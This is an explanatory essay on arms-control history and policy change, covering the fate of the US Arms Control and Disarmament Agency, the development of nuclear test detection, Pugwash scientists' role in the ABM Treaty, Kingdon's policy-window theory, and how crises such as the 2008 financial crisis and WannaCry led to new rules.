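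The largest achievement of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was probably the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Graham says the agency argued for it almost single-handedly within the government, against a State Department that wanted a shared nuclear force with its European allies. Goodby gives more of the credit to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, whose interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons eventually led to the treaty. The two accounts are compatible, because Rusk wanted a non-proliferation agreement while parts of his own department defended the shared force, which stood in its way, as ACDA officials pointed out in 1964. Graham and Goodby both worked for the agency, so their view that the treaties depended on it deserves somewhat less weight.

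In 1973, after Senator Henry Jackson had attacked the first strategic arms agreements, the Nixon White House cut the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's budget by 30 per cent and reduced its role to research and staffing. Fred Iklé, the next director, rebuilt the agency within a few years. Graham thinks he could do so because its legal mandate and its place in government had survived the cuts.

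### How the expertise dispersed

ACDA lost ground partly because it had succeeded, as other departments set up their own arms control offices, in part to compete with it. Expertise had spread so widely through the government by the 1990s that the agency kept an advantage only in a few areas, such as chemical disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation, according to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. Tierney's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1995), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Cold War was over and that other departments could do most of the remaining work. Tierney could cite the State Department's inspector general, who had found in 1992 that ACDA was losing ground.

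The United States government gave up ACDA, its arms control agency, to get the Chemical Weapons Convention ratified. It wanted to ratify the treaty by early 1997 so that it could help shape the inspection rules. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, could block the vote, and he wanted ACDA merged into the State Department. According to the Arms Control Association's *'Not with a bang but a whimper'*, two successive secretaries of state also wanted the merger, which made the agency easy to give up. The State Department absorbed ACDA and its 250 employees on 1 April 1999 (Government Executive, *Federal agency disappears into the night*, 1999).

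John Holum, the last director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, tried to save its most useful features. He negotiated an agreement under which a new under secretary would attend every National Security Council meeting on arms control and could send the president a memorandum that the secretary of state had to forward. President Clinton wrote the right to attend into a directive in 1998 so that it would outlast his administration.

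The arrangement worked for the last 20 months of Clinton's presidency. Holum describes in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* how it then broke down. President George W. Bush gave the post to John Bolton, who disdained formal arms control and let the offices that worked on it languish. In 2005 and 2006 the department combined the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus and removed senior posts. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, when Congress's auditors reviewed the change, the department could not show that it had met its objectives.

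By 2013, Holum wrote, specialists were retiring or leaving in frustration, and the department was slow to replace them. It preferred to give senior jobs to career diplomats, who typically changed posts every three years. Diplomats who spent years mastering arms control often saw their careers stall. Holum doubted that anyone could reconstruct the general counsel's office, whose lawyers had kept an exhaustive record of past negotiations and knew the terms of every treaty. A later plan would combine the department's two remaining bureaus. Current and former officials quoted in the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity further.

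It is harder to show that the loss changed any outcome. The United States negotiated New START in 2010 without ACDA, and in 2013 it agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Holum attributes the relative ease of the Syrian plan to the experts and procedures that already existed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so some of the competence was by then in an international organisation. The Bush administration withdrew from the ABM Treaty because it did not want the treaty, and a better-staffed agency would hardly have changed that. Holum also had a personal stake in how the merger looked. Still, nobody seems to dispute that experienced people left, and the next president who wanted a complicated treaty would have had fewer of them to call on.

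### Learning to detect a nuclear test

Scientists from many countries worked on detecting nuclear tests, and their work outlasted the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). It began in July and August 1958, when Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva at Eisenhower's suggestion. This Conference of Experts was meant to work out whether a control system could detect violations of a test ban. The scientists agreed that it could, which seemed to settle the matter, and proposed a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, with inspections on the ground when a signal looked suspicious.

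The experts' confidence did not last. Explosions in the air, under water and in space posed few problems, but their view of underground tests was based on very little data, and new American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than they had expected. Theorists then pointed out that a country could muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavern, so that distant seismographs might miss it. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, follow the dispute through two more technical working groups and an advisory group on seismic research, by which time the scientists were arguing about the data as well as the politics.

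Because of the gap in seismological knowledge, a ban on underground tests seemed to need inspectors on Soviet soil. The American and Soviet governments never agreed on how many, so the 1963 treaty left underground tests out. The American government had meanwhile begun to pay for seismology on a much larger scale, including a network of more than a hundred standard instruments around the world. Earthquake researchers also used the recordings, so the network had supporters with no interest in arms control.

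In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which government scientists from East and West would meet regularly to design an international exchange of seismic data. Their mandate left the politics of a nuclear test ban to the diplomats, which helped the group survive the early 1980s, when talks on a full ban had stopped. The scientists also tried out their designs, starting in 1984 with a trial in which stations in more than 30 countries exchanged summary readings, such as the time a wave arrived. A second trial in 1991 added the recorded waveforms, which analysts need to check each other's conclusions. A third began in January 1995, with stations sending data to a prototype international centre near Washington.

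Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in January 1994. By then the seismologists could offer diplomats a design with two tiers of stations, in which a primary group reports continuously and an auxiliary group supplies data on request. They also had data formats, software, and analysts in several dozen countries who had practised together. The 1996 treaty adopted this design, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. The negotiators in 1994 could look at the results of trials, whereas those in 1958 had only a report, which a few new explosions could undermine.

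Two decades of preparation were evidently not necessary for every part of the monitoring system. The treaty also provides for 60 stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound under water and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material. The Group of Scientific Experts had worked only on seismology, and research on low-frequency sound had largely lapsed once most testing moved underground. Specialists still designed these networks in about two years, during the negotiations. The earlier preparation mattered most for underground tests, where previous negotiations had failed and where a government would be most likely to cheat.

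An organisation in Vienna has since built most of the network, and its stations recorded all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The US Senate voted it down in October 1999, six months after ACDA closed. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

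## How personal networks carry ideas and trust

The seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 worked for their governments. Scientists from the rival blocs had also been meeting since 1957, without an official mandate, at the Pugwash conferences. Supporters of Track II diplomacy often cite these conferences as proof that private conversations can change what a government will agree to. Their main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the Soviet Union accepted tight limits on missile defence. Soviet scientists had heard the case for such limits from American colleagues years earlier, but it is much less clear whether the treaty depended on those conversations.

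### Who came to Pugwash

In July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that he, Albert Einstein and nine other scholars had signed. It warned of the hydrogen bomb and asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Two years later 22 people, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had a house there, paid the costs. The organisers invited scientists as individuals, and nobody spoke for a government (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*).

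The Pugwash conferences were by invitation only. A small Continuing Committee drew up each guest list, often on the recommendation of past participants, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. By 1967, about 430 people had attended at least one conference (Kraft and Sachse 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). The founders were mostly senior physicists of roughly the same age, and some had known each other before the war. Participants promised not to tell outsiders who had said what. The committee also set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged concerts, picnics and walks. Time magazine reported that at the 19th conference, in Sochi, the leading Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov threw a Frisbee with the American scholar Marshall Shulman.

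The talks were unofficial, but the Soviet government chose delegates it considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Many belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. The Western founders could criticise their own governments openly but had far less access to them. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation from London, and Eugene Rabinowitch, his closest American ally, were political outsiders who relied on better-connected colleagues to reach ministers. In a centralised state, the few scientists whom the leaders trust can reach the people who decide, which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls the "paradox of state strength". Western governments took more interest after the Moscow conference of 1960, and men with official connections, such as Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, began to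 attend.

Neither of the two common theories of how such meetings reduce the risk of war quite fits the ABM case. The first is that participants who have no instructions to follow can think up policies that officials could not safely suggest, and then take them home. In the ABM case, the idea already existed when the talks began. The second is that people who meet repeatedly learn what the other side intends, and each government becomes more willing to believe that its rival will keep an agreement. But in the ABM case, the trust grew between scientists rather than governments.

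### Why a missile shield can speed up an arms race

An anti-ballistic missile destroys an incoming nuclear missile before it lands. Showing why it might be harmful took some argument, because a weapon that only protects people sounds harmless.

Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack as long as 200 of its warheads would reach their targets. If its rival builds a shield that stops half of them, the country needs to launch 400. Building more warheads is usually the simplest and cheapest response to a shield, so both sides end up with more weapons and neither is safer.

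A shield can also make a crisis more dangerous. Interceptors that can stop 100 warheads are almost useless against 1,000. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 of those warheads on the ground, the interceptors might stop the rest. When both countries have shields, each therefore has a reason to fire before the other does.

The arms race was already following this pattern. The Soviet Union began deploying interceptors around Moscow in 1962–63 and eventually built 64. The United States responded by developing missiles that each carried several warheads, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal, according to *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025). Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, has campaigned for arms control.

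The American strategists Adler describes had developed this reasoning in the United States. It was unfamiliar in Moscow, where the armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. An officer with such a plan would not see why a shield that rewards striking first was a problem.

### From American physicists to the Soviet leadership

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives the fullest account of how the idea of limiting missile defences spread. The crucial year seems to have been 1964. American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not stop a determined opponent and would provoke a race between offence and defence, and they proposed a treaty to limit them. In January the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical, but later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. Two American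 scientists who knew him before and after thought those meetings had changed his mind.

Much of the persuading took place outside the main Pugwash conferences, which were too short and crowded for it. A smaller Soviet-American group, chaired by Millionshchikov and the American chemist Paul Doty, met alongside them from 1961 to 1975. The two sides would have struggled to form this group without Pugwash, because in 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about nuclear policy and few of them knew each other.

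A Soviet physicist could have read the case against missile defence in American journals, but the journals presented it as advice about American security. In a private conversation, an American could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union. The Soviet listener then had to judge whether the American was sincere or was trying to talk the Soviet Union out of a useful weapon, which was easier when the two had known each other for years.

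The next step was to persuade the Soviet government. *Arms Control Physics*, a 1989 article by von Hippel, names Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, as two people who helped. Scientists of their rank had connections to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister and the commission that handled arms control. Soviet leaders were also following the talks. At a conference in 1967, a prominent Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a military official from his own delegation argued against them, and news of the disagreement reached political leaders. That December, Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the smaller group. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent, who could have reported directly to the leadership.

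The evidence is weakest for the most important step, since hardly any document shows a scientist making the stability argument to a Soviet leader. Evangelista points out that the Soviet government later made the same argument, both in public and in private talks with the Americans, so somebody must have explained it to the leadership. But Soviet negotiators may have used the argument without believing it, because adopting the Americans' vocabulary was a convenient way to signal that they were ready to make a deal.

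Von Hippel (2013) reports that in the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues about missile defence. The scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such systems were futile and counterproductive, and they asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The Reagan administration was promoting a new missile shield at the time, so the Soviet scientists had a reason to remind the Americans of their earlier views, but their account agrees with what the Americans remembered.

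### Martin's test

In 2022 Rani Martin, a researcher interested in whether philanthropists should pay for Track II diplomacy, used this case to test six claims that supporters of such diplomacy make. She relied mostly on Evangelista's evidence.

| Claim about Track II talks | Martin's grade | Evidence from Pugwash |
|---|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans already had the argument and set out to spread it |
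| The talks change what participants want | Strong positive evidence | The head of the Soviet delegation became more sympathetic during 1964 |
| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak positive evidence | Few other contacts existed, though some Soviet citizens turned against missile defence after reading and thinking about it |
| Participants change policy by passing ideas to their governments | Weak positive evidence | Soviet members had excellent access, but almost no record of their advice survives |
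| Shared information and personal ties make each side surer that the other will keep an agreement | None for shared information; strong for personal ties | Scientists came to trust each other, but the governments did not use Pugwash to exchange military plans |
| Participants promote solutions that both sides can accept | Weak positive evidence | Limits on missile defence improved relations, though they probably did little to slow the arms race |

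The "strong" grade for personal ties needs some care because Martin thinks the trust between scientists probably did not spread to officials. It helped the Americans persuade their Soviet friends, but it gave neither government more confidence that the other would keep the treaty.

Her most important admission is that, on the fourth claim, she considers two accounts of the Soviet decision about equally likely. In the first, the leaders' technical advisers all thought missile defence would never work, so the leaders lost little by giving it up and gained a diplomatic success. They would have agreed to limits whether or not they believed that defences were destabilising. In the second, which is Evangelista's view, many people in Moscow were still optimistic about the technology, and the leaders needed the scientists' argument before they would limit it.

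Martin nevertheless calls the case a "big win" for Track II diplomacy, a stronger claim than those odds support. An even chance that the network mattered could still interest a funder, since conferences cost little compared with missiles. She chose a famous case because she suspects that a few large successes account for most of the good that such talks do. Her study therefore shows what Track II can achieve at its best, but provides little evidence about the average dialogue.

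She is also cautious about the treaty itself. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a shield against a full-scale attack by the other. In her view the main benefit was diplomatic, because the two governments had publicly accepted similar ideas about deterrence, and this made later negotiations easier.

### What interests and domestic politics explain

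Other historians hardly mention scientists' conferences when they explain the same treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their position in the world and at home. Richard Nixon became president in 1969 wanting a missile defence system, partly so that he could trade it for a halt to the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. But the Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending. In August 1969, funding for the system survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. By late 1970 Nixon had little progress to show on Vietnam or China, and the White House pushed the arms talks forward because it needed a success somewhere. In May 1971 the two governments agreed on the framework for the treaty.

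Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the American offer was a bargain between officials who wanted opposite things. Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Secretary of State William Rogers thought missile defences were dangerous and wanted as few as possible. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American technology would produce far better defences than the Soviets could build, and they wanted 12 sites. After the Senate vote, Laird and Packard doubted that Congress would pay for more than two, so they began to support a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the limit Congress had imposed on the United States.

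In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and the Soviet delegation immediately accepted low limits in principle. Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer, because Congress now seemed willing to fund more sites. The Americans spent much of the following year asking for four sites to the Soviets' one, and later for two to one. The final treaty allowed two each. It also allowed research on new kinds of defence and included the right to withdraw that Laird's side had insisted on, which the United States used thirty years later.

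These accounts explain the American side of the treaty much better than Pugwash does, including the timing of the offer, the low numbers and the exit clause. They also offer a simple motive for the Soviet government. Cameron describes missile defence as the Soviets' greatest concern in the talks. A Soviet leader who feared losing an interceptor race to the Americans had good reason to stop it, even if he had never heard the stability argument.

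The best evidence that the network had influence is the change in the Soviet position. The Soviet government rebuffed President Johnson when he proposed limits on missile defence in the mid-1960s, but by 1970 it was asking for them. Soviet scientists had argued for limits in the intervening years, some of them before the American system became a serious threat. Fear of American technology could also explain why the government changed its mind, since Johnson gave in to political pressure in 1967 and decided to deploy a national system. But the head of the Soviet delegation had already changed his mind in 1964, which that fear does not explain. Both explanations can be true, with the scientists providing the reasons and the American programme making them urgent. The network probably made it easier for the Soviet government to agree, but the treaty seems unlikely to have come about without the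 Senate's opposition and Nixon's need for a success.

*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists other influences besides the scientists, including the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race, Soviet memories of the Second World War and American protest. Von Hippel gives an example of protest and expertise working together. When the US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, Congress started listening to the scientists who said the system would be easy to defeat only after residents objected. The scientists had the same argument in both countries, but they needed personal access to a few leaders in Moscow and angry voters in Washington.

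### The black boxes of 1962

Pugwash scientists also came up with their own proposal for easing the dispute over on-site inspections, which was holding up a ban on underground tests. The Soviet government regarded such inspections as spying. Both governments considered the proposal, but neither put it into practice.

At the London conference of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismographs, soon called "black boxes", inside the nuclear powers' territory. The host country could not tamper with a box without leaving traces, and no foreigners would have to live beside it. Recordings made close to a tremor would help experts recognise more earthquakes as earthquakes, leaving fewer unexplained events and less need for inspection visits.

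Nikita Khrushchev soon took up the idea, writing to President Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept three automatic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. He believed this would satisfy the Americans because he understood that their negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had spoken of eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three. When the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, they dropped the automatic stations too.

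Von Hippel describes the deadlock in one place as the United States insisting on more inspections than the Soviet Union would allow, and in another he blames a "paranoid" Soviet leadership. The scientists had found an instrument that both sides could accept, but the governments were stuck on the number of inspections, which no instrument could settle. Kennedy needed enough inspections to convince a suspicious Senate, while Khrushchev had to keep the number low enough to convince colleagues who thought the inspectors would be spies. In the ABM case, the leaders already had reasons to want what the scientists recommended, and Martin thinks the network could succeed only because of this.

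The misunderstanding about Dean also shows a danger of informal talk. A remark in a private conversation can sound like an offer, and a leader who acts on it may feel cheated when the other government disowns it.

American instruments eventually operated on Soviet soil. In May 1986 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, invited an American environmental group to check that the Soviet Union was keeping its promise to suspend nuclear tests. American seismologists set up their equipment in Kazakhstan, about 200 km from the test site, and a congressman held up the first recording in the House of Representatives. That summer the House voted to join the Soviet moratorium, although American tests continued until 1992. Von Hippel's account does not suggest that Velikhov was reviving the 1962 plan. The biggest change since 1962 was that the Soviet leader wanted outsiders to see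 that he was not testing.

### Where networks break

Leaders may ignore even the scientists who have access to them. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and used his position to ask Khrushchev for fewer large tests. Khrushchev ignored him, and Sakharov later became a dissident. Evangelista notes that scientists in the United States had to compete with many other groups for the government's attention. Officials on both sides were inclined to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, according to a review of his book in Physics Today.

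The Pugwash leaders' access depended partly on their respectability, which they nearly lost because of their first sponsor, Eaton. He called publicly for friendship with the Soviet Union and, in a 1958 television interview, compared the FBI to the Gestapo. The Ford Foundation then refused to fund the conferences, which it considered too political. In 1960 the American organisers announced that Eaton would no longer be a sponsor, but the next year a Senate subcommittee still published a report claiming that communists had exploited the meetings.

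The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and tried, with mixed success, to dictate what its delegates said. A Soviet scientist could lose his place if he agreed too openly with the Americans, but they would stop being interested in him if he only repeated the official line. The Western participants could not always tell whether a Soviet colleague was expressing his own view or following instructions. They accepted this because the state's control over its delegates also kept Moscow connected to the conferences. A delegate free of all control would probably have been less useful to them, since his government would have had little reason to trust his report.

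It would be hard to recreate these conditions elsewhere. Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Soviet physicists had, and whether those leaders could follow scientific advice against the military's wishes. He also observes that Chinese and Americans already meet in many other settings, so a conference of arms control scientists would be less special than it was in 1957.

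The network was also small. Kraft and Sachse find that in many countries its early development depended on two or three scientists. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, the two men whom von Hippel credits with persuading the Soviet government, both died in 1973. The Soviet-American group that Millionshchikov had chaired stopped meeting two years later. Their deaths may not have been the reason, but new appointees could not quickly replace friendships that had taken a decade to form.

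Much of the testimony about the network's influence comes from its own members. In September 1972 a draft report among Millionshchikov's papers, addressed to the leadership of the Academy of Sciences, listed six agreements that had drawn on Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty. Millionshchikov led the Soviet group and was reporting to the body that supported it, so he had good reason to be generous about its influence. *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (Velikhov, 1989), also written by a participant, credits Soviet scientists with persuading their leaders to play down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s. Both men knew far more about Soviet decisions than any outsider, but they were describing the success of their own circle.

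The organisers' accounts give 22 participants for the first conference, but 23 people took part. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist, agreed to stay off the list so that the meeting would look more moderate. The omission was sensible politics in 1957, but it is a reason to check the organisation's version of other events.

The participants' influence is difficult to check because they valued discretion. They did much of their business in person or by telephone, and the committee's minutes are often little more than a list of topics. Kraft and Sachse suggest that the organisation's long survival is a sign that governments found it useful. Its survival is weak evidence of influence on any particular treaty, since people may keep attending a conference because they enjoy it or want to know what the other side is thinking. A record of the Soviet leaders discussing the scientists' advice would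 be better evidence, but historians still know very little about what those leaders heard before they agreed to limit missile defence.

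## Why a crisis makes action possible

American scientists proposed a treaty to limit missile defences in 1964, and the American and Soviet governments signed one in 1972. By then the politics had changed far more than the technical argument. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon set out a theory about proposals that stall for years and then advance quickly. According to Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon based it on interviews with more than 240 people involved in American federal policy, mainly on health and transport.

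Kingdon adapted the "garbage can" model, a 1972 account of how universities make decisions. According to the model, problems, answers and decision-makers in large organisations drift about separately and combine unpredictably, so people may not start with a problem and work towards an answer. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the 1972 description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

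### Problems, proposals and politics

Governments put up with many bad conditions without treating them as problems to solve. According to *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022), this can change when an indicator such as unemployment worsens, an existing programme fails, or an accident draws attention to a condition. Somebody still has to convince officials of what the problem is. After a false warning of a missile attack, one adviser may blame the radar, another the officers on duty and a third the number of missiles ready to fire. More information about the radar won't settle which of these the government should fix.

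Meanwhile specialists work on proposals, often with no crisis in mind. They criticise and recombine one another's ideas, and officials slowly get used to suggestions that once sounded odd. The proposals that last tend to be workable and affordable, to fit the specialists' values, and to have some chance of winning a majority. International ownership of uranium mines had no such chance in 1946, though inspection of civilian reactors eventually did.

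Politics is the third of Kingdon's "streams". It includes who governs, what parties and interest groups want, and what politicians believe the public mood is. Elections and budgets follow their own calendar, so politics can become favourable to a proposal without a crisis, or stay unfavourable throughout one.

A policy window opens when a worsening problem or a political change makes leaders receptive to proposals. In the theory, a proposal cannot open the window itself. Even a very good draft treaty won't make a government want a treaty, so the people who wrote it have to wait for an accident or an election.

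Policy entrepreneurs join the three streams. They invest time and reputation in a proposal and look for a chance to present it as the answer to whatever is troubling the government. Kingdon thought they had limited power and compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave" (quoted in Cairney and Jones, 2016, *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*). Cairney and Jones explain that the proposal has to be drafted in advance because attention jumps quickly from one subject to another, whereas a workable proposal takes a long time to develop.

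Once a proposal is on the agenda, a minister or other political leader still has to win a majority for it through concessions and package deals. The American offer on missile defence in 1970 came out of a bargain like this.

### Why the theory is hard to refute

The theory's central prediction, according to Zohlnhöfer and Herweg in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, is that an agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, the three streams are ready to join, and an entrepreneur promotes the change.

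The missile defence treaty fits the theory well, but a failure would have fit just as easily. If the talks had collapsed in 1971, a historian could have said that the politics weren't ready. Mucciaroni thinks nobody can refute the theory as a whole, for roughly this reason. A government's agenda contains only things its leaders consider problems, and nothing gets there against the wishes of everybody in power, so no researcher will ever find a counterexample to either claim.

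A fair test of the theory would record beforehand which proposals were ready and how favourable the politics was, then count how often agendas changed with and without a window. Most researchers have written case studies instead. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite reviews that found 645 articles applying the theory between 2000 and 2022, and they accept that some authors may still use it for storytelling. Cairney and Jones examined 41 applications, most of them from a leading supporter's list of good examples, and found that few engaged seriously with other research on policymaking. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say that the research has improved since then, and they describe an international network of scholars working from shared hypotheses.

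Another of Mucciaroni's criticisms matters more for arms control. He finds that Kingdon's theory explains when an agenda changes better than why, because it concentrates on temporary conditions, such as political majorities and public moods, and largely leaves out lasting institutions and history. He points out that items often reach the agenda because earlier efforts to put them there failed. The theory is therefore little help to anyone who wants to know whether the Baruch Plan influenced the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

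Kingdon also studied a single democratic government, while a treaty needs at least two governments, and one may be a dictatorship. Herweg and colleagues argue that the theory can cover autocracies with some changes. Officials in an autocracy may hide an accident that reflects badly on the leader's policy, and a leader who controls the press can ignore it. Rivals negotiating an agreement also need the window to be open in both countries at once. In the mid-1960s, President Johnson wanted to discuss limits on missile defence, but the Soviet leaders did not. The period when both countries are ready may be short, which makes a text that both sides already know more useful.

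### Disasters and organised advocates

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are one way a window can open. His definition, which Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or is a sign that worse could follow, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The definition excludes a slow build-up of missiles and a near-accident that an air force keeps secret for thirty years.

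In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using congressional hearings to trace what politicians discussed after each event and who testified. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reports that most of the events changed which issues dominated their field. The events could also mobilize interest groups, which often tried to widen the issue or contain it.

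The effect of a disaster depended partly on who had organised beforehand. Scientists and engineers had formed a community around earthquakes, and after a large one they could bring Congress a programme of research and safer building. No comparable group had formed around hurricanes, so the hearings after them dealt more with relief for victims.

This supports the claim that organisations matter, since the amount of damage alone did not determine what Congress discussed. But hurricanes, unlike earthquakes, also come every year and with some warning, so a single one may surprise politicians less. And Birkland measured discussion, which often doesn't lead to a law.

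Petridou and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance whether an event will become a focusing event. This makes it easy to collect famous disasters that led to reform and overlook similar ones that did not.

Advocates benefit from a disaster mainly because they can present it as a failure of policy, arguing that different rules would have prevented it or reduced the harm. An advocate whose proposal the government rejected five years earlier is well placed to make this argument. Opponents will call the disaster a freak accident or one operator's mistake, and if an organised industry backs them, they will have experts to support that view.

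### What a crisis changes, and for how long

Definitions of a crisis usually combine a threat to something fundamental, little time to respond, and great uncertainty about causes and remedies. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that these conditions shorten the time for decisions, weaken vetoes and make coordination more attractive.

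A head of government may spend only a few minutes a year on a subject like reactor safety, but after an accident it can fill the whole day. Doing nothing also becomes politically riskier. Voters seldom punish a government for neglecting prevention before a disaster, but they may punish it for handling one badly. The poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 greatly weakened George W. Bush's second term. Herweg and colleagues expect governments to act when a problem seems to threaten their re-election.

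A crisis weakens vetoes, partly because opponents who could once block a measure quietly now have to do it in public. Emergency powers also let leaders bypass some vetoes. Authority moves to a small group of ministers, officials and technical experts, and a specialist whom one of them already trusts may have more influence in a week than in the previous ten years.

These conditions also help people whose plans have little to do with the crisis. Petridou and colleagues cite an account of how Bush and Vice-President Dick Cheney used the political climate after the September 2001 attacks to argue that Saddam Hussein was linked to al-Qaeda. The invasion of Iraq followed in 2003. Some of its supporters had wanted to remove Saddam for years, and the attacks let them present this policy as a response to a new problem.

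Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's explanation of why windows close. People come to believe that the problem is solved, or that efforts to solve it are making no progress. The crisis passes, or a key person leaves. Sometimes no single proposal emerges. Drafting proposals in advance mainly helps with the last of these problems, and it can't prevent a key person from leaving. Chatham House adds that interest groups recover their strength and that a new crisis can displace the old one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) think most windows for major change close before anyone can use them.

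### The financial crisis and WannaCry

Chatham House names four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to lasting rules. The first is whether people frame the crisis as an isolated failure or a shared threat. The second is whether somebody has the legitimate authority to act, and the third is whether pathways for action, such as laws or international forums, already exist. The fourth is whether the main parties' incentives are aligned enough to sustain the change after the emergency.

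| Factor | Financial crisis of 2007–08 | WannaCry attack of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Experts understood how trouble spread from bank to bank | Political leaders presented it as a global, untargeted attack |
| Legitimate authority | Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre relied on its technical standing |
| Existing pathways | Financial Stability Forum and G20 | Informal contacts between officials and companies; no international body in charge |
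| Aligned incentives | All the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit | Widespread, random damage gave companies and public bodies reason to share information |

Two existing bodies became much more important after the financial crisis. The Group of Seven (G7) rich countries had set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after an earlier crisis in Asia, so that regulators, central bankers and finance ministries could share information. In 2009 governments turned it into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a stronger mandate to oversee the financial system and set standards. The G20, previously a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, became the main forum in which heads of government discussed the world economy.

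The new banking rules also built on earlier ones. Basel III, which required banks to hold more capital, was the third version of an agreement that dated from 1988. Some of the reforms work automatically. Regulators score the largest banks on the danger they pose to the financial system, and a bank that scores above a threshold faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital.

Governments under pressure clearly turned to the bodies they already had, but it is less clear that they would have failed without them. More than $2 trillion of asset value had disappeared and every large economy was in trouble at once, so finance ministers had strong reason to meet even without the Forum. The Forum had also existed for almost a decade without preventing the crisis.

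WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The National Cyber Security Centre had opened only the previous October, but it had absorbed older bodies, including the information-security arm of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

Chatham House's own account shows the limits of the centre's coordination. Private companies led the initial response. Some hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. An independent researcher stopped the attack that evening by buying a domain name. The British government later centralised its response to cyber crises and had its central emergency unit consider cyber risks.

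The attack hit many countries but led to very little international governance. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. The contrast between the British and international results is probably the best evidence in its study, because Britain already had an established authority when the attack came, while there was none internationally. Even so, a government can reorganise its own departments much more easily than it can persuade rivals to accept a common rule.

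The four factors make a sensible checklist, but Chatham House drew them from three crises, including Covid-19, and then used them to explain the same three. Such an explanation would fit almost any outcome because it has more factors than cases.

### When states accepted inspection

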